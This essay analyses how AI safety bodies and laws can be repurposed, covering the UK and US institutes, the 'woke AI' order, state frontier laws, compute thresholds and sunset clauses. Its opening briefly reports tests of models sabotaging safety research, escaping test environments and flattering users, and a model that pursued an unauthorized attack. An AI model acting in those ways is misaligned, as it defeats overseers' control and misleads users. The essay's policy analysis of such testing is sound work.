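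The British change removed one planned subject from the institute's work and added work on crime, but research on loss of control has continued. In 2026 the institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, whether they could break out of a closed test environment, and how readily they flatter users. It also tested their skill at hacking and biology.

A later change, the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, could matter more. The Cabinet Office also leads on getting the civil service to adopt AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Officials who want departments to use a model have a reason to dislike a report that it is unsafe. There is no sign yet that they have softened the institute's reports. In October AISI published an analysis of why a model in its own tests had pursued an unauthorized attack, which embarrassed both the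 developer and the institute.

### The American institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests and voluntary standards for AI. A year later, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship "under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He was accusing the previous government of using safety work for other ends, but he gave no example, and the institute had no power to limit anyone.

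| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Remit in 2023 | Misuse, effects on society (including bias), safeguards, loss of control | Tests and standards for safety and security, ways to authenticate AI-made content |
| Remit after 2025 | Security and crime, with no focus on bias or free speech | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models, and opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
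| Public work in 2026 | Hacking, biology, sabotage by models, flattery | Assessments of Chinese models, guidance on testing |

Observers disagreed about what the American change meant. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness".

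The testing supports MacKenzie, because it is serious safety work. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards removed so that it could see what the models were able to do. But the remit Lutnick gave CAISI supports Carvao, because it also includes protecting American companies from foreign regulation and securing "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A tester with those duties has a reason to withhold bad findings about American models.

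The White House has also intervened in how CAISI is run. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, dislike of Anthropic was reportedly part of the reason. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's new order on advanced AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, links this to worries that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

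Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote a letter asking for publication to resume, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that some results "are no longer being published".

But the halt was not complete. On July 8 CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. Later that month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Secrecy about dangerous abilities could partly explain the focus on Chinese models, since anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, while an unreleased American model may have weaknesses that attackers don't know about. Still, the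 public now learns from CAISI mainly about the faults of foreign products, which suits the aim of promoting American ones. Someone who looked only at which tests the staff run would miss this change of purpose.

The body's name may have changed again. Recent NIST notices refer to "CAISSI", and the extra letter apparently stands for "super", as in superintelligence. One notice introduces guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing such systems. The body seems to be doing more work on accidents, even though its name no longer includes "safety".

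The tests that could affect a model's release now fall under the June 2026 order. Under that order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough for developers to be asked to share them before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the tests measure hacking ability. The White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell if officials added a test for something else.

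### Equity and "woke AI"

Conservatives argue that the Biden administration had already used AI safety to promote unrelated policies. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI required companies planning the most powerful models to report to the government "on an ongoing basis", including on their safety tests. It also said that AI policies "must be consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Biden warned, in a passage Brookings quotes, that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". President Donald Trump described this as "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" and revoked the order on his first day back in office.

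The charge is partly right. Biden put equity and safety in one order, so anyone who wanted the safety tests got the equity policy as well. But they were in separate sections with plain headings, so the equity policy was hardly hidden. The reporting duty covered models that posed serious risks to security, the economy or public health. The equity section mostly set out how federal agencies should handle AI in areas such as policing, benefits, hiring and housing.

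NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023, mixed the subjects more closely. It listed "fair – with harmful bias managed" among seven features of trustworthy AI, alongside safety and security. What counts as harmful bias can be a political question. If a hiring model selects 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female ones, some people would call the gap itself bias, while others would first ask whether the applicants were equally qualified. But a medical model that misses skin cancer on dark skin is both biased and unsafe in the ordinary sense, so removing bias from safety guidance altogether would leave out real injuries.

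Trump responded with an order on July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also says that "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts. If a company breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing its model.

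The order's best example is a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. A government has good reason not to buy a model that gets history wrong. But neither Biden's order nor the NIST framework required such changes, so the example isn't evidence that federal safety policy caused the failure.

Critics say the order makes procurement a test of viewpoint. The truthfulness rule alone would be an ordinary quality standard. The neutrality rule is different because DEI is the only ideology it names, and the order defines DEI to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Training a model to explain pay gaps by discrimination is clearly a risk for a developer, while nothing in the order's examples suggests a risk in training it to explain them by personal choices, though that is a judgment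 too. Trump did not use neutral language on the day of the signing, when he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The philosopher Michael Gregory goes further in *From oversight to coercion*. He argues that calling ethical protections "woke" makes them politically harder to keep, and that "safety" has come to mean control by the state instead of protection of the public. He describes developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma. The protections may survive if every developer keeps them, but each fears losing contracts to a competitor that drops them, so they all do.

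His main example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which rested on other laws and concerned weapons and surveillance. He doesn't identify any contract that an agency ended under the July order. The order also has limits, since it lets companies comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, tells officials to leave room for different approaches, and covers only what the government buys. That last limit is weaker than it looks, because a developer that doesn't want to maintain a separate federal version could change the model for everyone. The text gives officials a way to favor one viewpoint, but proving that they had done so would take a pattern of decisions, such as accepting disclosures from conservative developers and rejecting similar ones from liberal developers.

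### Safety provisions and state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them in court. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* (2026) reports that the order also threatened states' shares of a $42 billion broadband program. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block the states". Only Congress can clearly override state laws, so the order also told officials to draft a bill to do so.

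The order said the draft bill "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety, among other subjects. Congress's attempt to ban state AI laws had collapsed that summer partly because Senator Marsha Blackburn and others feared it would override state laws protecting children. The exception removed this most damaging objection and let child-safety campaigners keep laws they already had. However, it covered only the draft bill, not the task force's lawsuits. The order named no exception for frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53.

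Frontier safety became part of the bargain in 2026, in the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Transformer reports that the bill would authorize $100 million for CAISI, which had about $15 million that year, and require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor. In return, it would override some state AI laws. Developers would face fewer conflicting rules, which is reasonable to want when 50 states can each write their own. Safety advocates would get a much stronger testing body and outside audits, which they had not managed to get from Congress alone.

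The exchange was uneven. Pre-emption would bind the states until Congress repealed it, while the authorization would only permit spending on CAISI, which Congress would have to fund in separate votes. A later Congress hostile to AI regulation could therefore withhold CAISI's funding and leave the state laws blocked without amending the act. Developers would also be free to ignore their auditors' recommendations.

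Supporters of the bill's safety aims had to accept a deregulatory one too, much as supporters of Biden's safety tests had to accept his equity policy. That doesn't make the safety provisions a pretext. The bill's terms were public, and Trahan may have thought a federal auditor was worth more than a collection of state laws.

Most Democrats refused to support the draft because they found its pre-emption clause too broad. That left it with little chance of passing, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. One of these, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law, making it harder for a future administration to redirect or abolish the body. But House rules capped the funding at $20 million, a fifth of the amount in the larger bill.

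## Narrow triggers and closed lists of risks

A law that sets out an agency's duties restrains later officials only as far as its wording does, so people who worry about repurposing often recommend a narrow trigger. A trigger is the condition that must be met before a rule applies or an official can use a power. It has four parts: whom the law covers, which harms count, what event activates it and what the official may then do.

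A fire code, for example, could apply only to halls that hold more than 100 people, list blocked exits as the only hazard, require a failed inspection, and let the inspector order the exits cleared but not close the hall. A hall booked by the mayor's opponents might well meet all three conditions, but the inspector still couldn't stop their meeting.

### Six laws and proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

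New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), but it also requires a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

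The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) if they pose a "systemic risk". Its *Article 51* sets out which models those are, and its *Article 93* lists the measures the European Commission can request. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is a proposal mainly for the US federal government.

| | Whom it covers | Which harms count | What activates it | What officials may do |
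|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage; also "other grave harms" of comparable severity | Start of training, release, safety incident (report in 72 hours) | Attorney general can seek injunctions, damages and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
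| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Release, safety incident (15 days) | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Release, safety incident (72 hours), operating in the state | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
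| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Models presumed capable above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" | Passing the compute line, or a Commission decision | Commission can request access, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
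| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 operations, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | Release, safety incident (15 days), a risk report every six months | Options include fines, bans on new releases and limits on released models |

### Calculating training compute

All six use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words the model trains on). Each parameter takes about six operations per token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

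For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 line in the EU act and Anthropic's proposal but well below the 10^26 line in the state laws. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens passes both:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The rule is rough because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, it would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state laws would not cover it.

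The state laws also count the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train exceeds the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. But a start-up that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly does not become a frontier developer in California, because the definition depends on the computing that the start-up itself used.

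The main advantage of such a number is that developers can work it out before they start training. An official who dislikes a small model's answers can't change how much computing was used to train it. Outsiders can check the number if they know the model's size and how much data it was trained on, though companies often keep both secret.

### Why the numbers age

The amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold. He may have found it more acceptable there because a misplaced threshold matters less in a law about publishing plans than in one that can stop a release. The legislature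 conceded his point in SB 53's findings, which warn that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need another law.

Better training methods make the problem worse over time. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's line of 10^25. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies can afford 10^26, and the law starts to cover models that are no longer at the frontier. Many large companies could already afford to reach the EU's line when the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost at tens of millions of euros.

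This is drift, as with the US minimum wage. A precise threshold allows drift but makes conversion harder, because officials can't reinterpret a number the way they reinterpreted "professional practice" in the Harrison Act.

A money threshold, by contrast, permits larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at market prices. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use twice as much compute before reaching that threshold. No official has to make this adjustment, but it only raises the compute limit, and it would exempt even more of the small, efficient models that worried Newsom.

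The revenue thresholds have a different weakness: they can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. A company with $50 million in revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research would avoid most of SB 53's duties, but Anthropic's proposal would cover it in full. A critic could see this broader coverage as a way to burden well-funded newcomers, but it also has a good safety reason, since a laboratory with $2 billion to spend can build a frontier model.

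None of these figures comes from a measurement of danger. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, a fifth of the final figure, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original law set its threshold at compute costs above $100 million until the amendment replaced that test with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

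### Who may change the numbers

One remedy for an outdated compute threshold is to let an agency update it. SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to reset its thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting by January 1, 2027. New York and Illinois also leave changes in scope to their legislatures, with official recommendations starting in 2028 and 2029, respectively. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds itself through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block.

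Letting an agency update the threshold is faster, but it brings back discretion. So few companies train frontier models that setting the threshold can amount to choosing which companies to target. Suppose that four developers have trained models with 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the agency raises the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, only the fourth developer is still covered. The agency could say that it wants to concentrate on the most powerful models, and that may be true. A critic would find it very hard to prove that the fourth company's politics had anything to do with the change.

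SB 1047 limited this discretion in one direction. The agency could change the threshold number of operations but not the $100 million floor, which was set in the statute and rose with inflation. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have covered a developer that spent $10 million. The floor worked like the cap of 50 in the example of the two legislators. But nothing similar stopped the agency from raising the threshold to exempt a favored developer.

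The EU act gives officials more discretion, because the Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that this power is for models as capable as those above the threshold. The criteria on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the compute used. Guidance from the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. These criteria are sensible, and a designation power is the best answer to Newsom's objection. But the criteria have no fixed weights, so two officials could apply them to the same model in good faith and disagree.

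Developers of models above the threshold can argue for an exemption on the grounds that their model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). This makes the rule fairer to developers of large but harmless models. But officials can also use exemptions to do favors, as the FCC's waiver of its ownership cap for Nexstar suggests.

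Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and it calls for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against too much discretion. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on compute. A capability threshold would correspond more closely to the danger, but someone would have to choose the tests and the passing scores.

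A legislature could compromise by letting the agency change the threshold only within a fixed range, say from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, with each change applying to every developer and only to models trained afterwards. The agency could then respond to better training methods, but could not retroactively regulate a model because its developer had angered the agency. A dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations would still not be covered until the legislature acted.

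### What a hostile official could do

AI laws are too new to show whether narrow triggers prevent repurposing. There is no prominent case of any of these laws being used for another end, but there has been little opportunity for one. SB 1047 never became law, Anthropic's framework is only a proposal, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the EU's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act also narrowed their bill by replacing a reference to a psychiatric manual with a list of named conditions, but nobody has enforced that bill either.

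The alternative is to read each text as a hostile official would. Suppose an attorney general wants to punish a developer because its model gives unflattering answers about her record. In California, she would have to show one of the three causes of harm listed in SB 53: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful supervision; or a model that evades control. Unflattering answers fit none of these categories, and they would not meet the law's casualty threshold of more than 50 people killed or injured.

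Under all three state laws, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Without that exclusion, if a model's cyberattack closed a company's website for an afternoon, it might count as a catastrophe, since a 1 percent fall in the shares of a $200 billion company is $2 billion. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a state official can't use them to fight the Pentagon's use of AI.

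SB 1047 limited its open-ended category of "other grave harms" to those comparable in severity to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Its duty to avoid an "unreasonable risk" left more room for political misuse, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release before any harm occurred. The attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge that the model might cause a disaster.

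The EU definition of systemic risk, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, gives officials far more discretion than the American lists do. It includes foreseeable negative effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A model that gives millions of people slanted political answers could plausibly qualify. The breadth serves a purpose, because a model that discriminated against loan applicants across Europe could do great harm without killing anyone, and the American lists would not cover it.

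The EU's powers are also the strongest of those already in law. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials request access to a model, including its source code, if they state their legal basis, purpose and reasons. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. Article 93 allows a request for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article itself requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". A commissioner who wanted leverage over American companies in a trade dispute would get more from these powers than from the three state laws combined, though there is no sign that anyone has tried.

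### Violations that need no catastrophe

A closed list of harms does not prevent selective enforcement of the duties that come with it. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety plan. If the plan promises new tests after every substantial change to a model, an attorney general who dislikes the developer could argue that an untested update was substantial and sue, while ignoring the same lapse at another company.

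This also gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a commitment to run 20 specific tests. The law requires each plan to cover ten subjects, from security to internal use, but leaves most of the details to the developer.

The low penalties limit how much damage a hostile official can do. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the largest developers. A lawsuit accusing a developer of hiding a catastrophic risk could cost it much more in lost customers, but the fine itself gives an official little leverage. It also does little to deter a reckless company. New York's original penalties were ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

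New York also has a provision that looks like a license, and Illinois has a similar rule. From January, large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the law. The New York office has no stated power to reject a truthful statement, so it can't withhold permission as the FCC can. But it can add reporting requirements that promote "safety and transparency", and the act doesn't define "safety". An official could use that word to demand information well outside the list of catastrophes, though a court might object that the request didn't fit the act's purpose.

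Anthropic's proposal would give an agency strong powers but let it use them only under narrow conditions. Under one of its options, the agency could act only on four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. Another option would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

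The list still leaves the agency some discretion. An agency that disliked a developer could decide that the developer's evaluator needed three more weeks and block the next release until the evaluator got them. A court could check whether other developers' evaluators had received the same time, so the requirement for equal treatment may matter more than the list.

Narrow coverage can make abuse easier. If a rule burdens 10,000 companies, an official who misuses it makes many enemies, some with allies in the legislature. If it covers only five, the official faces fewer opponents, and when one company is targeted, the other four may welcome the harm to a competitor. Exempting small firms is usually worth this risk, but it does not protect the developers still covered.

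### Powers in other laws

A narrow law limits only the powers it creates. All three state laws provide that their duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Such clauses are common, and they stop a company from using a new safety law as a defense to an ordinary lawsuit. They also let an attorney general who finds SB 53 too narrow use her state's general consumer-protection law instead.

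A state law can't bind the federal government either. SB 53 was already in force in June, but its careful list of catastrophes didn't protect Anthropic when the Commerce Department used an export law to restrict two of the company's models.

The state laws take away some other powers, but only from local governments. California bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A hostile city council therefore has fewer options, but state and federal officials keep the powers they had.

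A legislature can also widen its own list. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill Didech introduced in Illinois, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for child protection as well as public safety. That would be an ordinary change of law, not repurposing, since the new aim is in the title.

Congress could go further than the states and make a new AI law the only law under which federal officials can restrict a released model on safety grounds. That would have ruled out the June letter. But if a model turned out to be dangerous in a way the law didn't list, officials would have to ask Congress for a new power while people kept using the model.

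## Sunset clauses and forced renewal

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This means that supporters of the power need to win a vote to keep it, rather than critics needing to win one to stop officials from using it beyond its purpose, as they would with a permanent law.

Forced renewal dates back at least to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in the Federalist Papers that this would make legislators reconsider the army regularly "in the face of their constituents", while the opposition raised the alarm. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes a tradeoff in sunset clauses. An agency that needs renewal has more reason to do what Congress wanted, but whoever controls Congress on the renewal date also has more power over the law.

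Some sunset clauses end a whole law, while others end a single power within it. A mandatory review only requires officials to report on the law by a certain date. If the legislature ignores the report, the law continues.

### When a critic will let a power expire

In the earlier example, two legislators prefer policies of 25 and 60, and the agency head moved policy to 60 from their compromise of 45. Suppose the law now expires unless both legislators vote to renew it, and party leaders offer only a renewal without changes, which would keep policy at 60.

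If expiry means no restriction at all, policy goes to 0. The lenient legislator is 25 points from 0 and 35 points from 60, so she lets the law expire. The strict one would then be 60 points from his ideal, so he has good reason to offer her a compromise. She prefers any policy between 0 and 50 to expiry, so he could save the law by agreeing to write a cap of 45 into it.

Now suppose the law guards against a serious danger, and the lenient legislator considers expiry as bad as a policy of minus 30. That is 55 points from her preferred policy, while the current policy of 60 is still 35 points away, so she votes to renew it even though she dislikes it as much as before. She would be indifferent between renewal and expiry if she considered expiry as bad as a policy of minus 10. A sunset clause helps a critic only if she can tolerate the lapse, so defenders of the power can win by making a lapse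 look frightening and refusing to offer an amended version.

### Section 215 and the secret program

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set many of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations, with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

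Congress renewed the power in 2006 after an intense debate, and again in 2010 and 2011. From 2006 the court also let the National Security Agency (NSA) use it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant to terrorism because some of the records might be. Some members of Congress knew about the collection from classified briefings, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share a written summary with the rest of the House, so many members voted for renewal without knowing how the government was using the power.

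Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. A bill to end it failed in the Senate in November 2014, two votes short of the 60 it needed. But section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and senators who blocked reform again would have lost the whole power. After a one-day lapse, the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 votes to 32. The act ended the bulk collection. It also extended the expired powers to December 15, 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Amendments to FISA Expiring on December 15 2019*).

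This is good evidence that a deadline can force a concession, since a similar bill had failed without one a few months earlier. The 2010 and 2011 renewals show that a deadline does little when legislators lack the facts. The case is not clearly repurposing, because the government was still looking for terrorists, though it had stretched the meaning of "relevant" very far. Two federal appeals courts found the program likely illegal, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

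Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020. The House had passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, but EFF reports that the two chambers never agreed on a bill. A lapse was easier to tolerate by then because the NSA had already shut down the narrower phone-records program that replaced bulk collection, investigators could keep using section 215 in existing cases, and an older, weaker records power came back into force.

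### Section 702 and a lapse without an end

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A court approves the procedures each year but not the individual targets. Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant.

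Critics say officials have used this foreign-intelligence power against Americans. An opinion piece at Common Dreams quotes the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, on searches for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found sufficient foreign ties for only eight of the search terms. The donor search could have been careless, and nobody has shown that the FBI was trying to help the campaign's opponent.

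Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics had hoped the 2024 vote would limit the power. It wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for such searches into law, but supporters also used it to extend the power. JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) notes that the renewal added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center objected in January testimony that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies.

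FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had begun tightening its own rules before the 2024 renewal, so the new law can't explain the whole drop. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to act early, much as the agency head in the example might hold policy below 50 until after the vote.

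At the next deadline, in April 2026, Congress rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, and extended the powers for only 10 days (New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026)). After another extension of six weeks, a Senate vote on a further one failed in June when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)), and Section 702 expired on June 12. Privacy was not the only issue, and Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass.

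The surveillance continued after section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals last until they run out, and the court had reportedly given a one-year approval in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In the numerical example, policy would stay at 60 for nine months after the law expired. Because of this delay, a legislator could refuse renewal without any immediate danger. That may be why Congress let section 702 lapse even though the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The delay also gave the government less reason to compromise.

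As of early December, supporters want to put the renewal of section 702 into the annual defense bill. EFF and more than 25 other groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. A legislator who wanted section 702 to remain expired would also have to vote against the whole defense bill.

The executive branch may also find a substitute for a lapsed law. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance in the law's absence. Presidents filled a similar gap after the Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, using emergency powers to keep its export controls running until 2018. Congress then passed the permanent law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

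### How the fentanyl ban became permanent

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that has caused most of the recent overdose deaths in the United States. Chemists could alter the molecule slightly to make a drug that was not on the government's list of banned substances. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration issued a temporary order banning a whole class of fentanyl-like substances, defined by five kinds of change to the molecule.

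The order was due to expire in February 2020. Congress extended it for 15 months and then kept extending it, usually as part of large spending bills and once for only three weeks. In July 2025 Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which made the ban permanent.

Critics had objected that the class included substances nobody had tested, and early government tests suggested that a few had little or no opioid effect. The critics also opposed applying mandatory minimum sentences to the class. The permanent law made research easier but kept those sentences, so the critics got only part of what they wanted from seven years of deadlines.

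Legislators vote on the danger they fear, including the danger to their own careers. Those who let the ban lapse could expect blame for the next overdose deaths, so expiry was worth well below minus 10 to most of them. The real danger was probably smaller than they feared. Fentanyl itself and the variants already on the list would have stayed illegal, and a 1986 law lets prosecutors treat close copies of banned drugs as banned, though they have more to prove.

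The ban's history shows how a temporary power can survive without much fresh scrutiny. It can't show whether a sunset prevents repurposing, because there is no sign that officials used the ban for anything but drug control. Gersen found no general rule on whether temporary measures survive. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, but let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, concludes from American state laws that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit".

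A sunset clause might also help a doubtful power pass by reassuring its opponents. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this by showing 1,639 American adults descriptions of laws with and without sunsets. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Because the participants were not legislators bargaining over a bill, the result is only suggestive for Congress.

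### Expiry and review dates in AI law

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have no expiry date. Officials only have to review them, and none of those reviews has come due.

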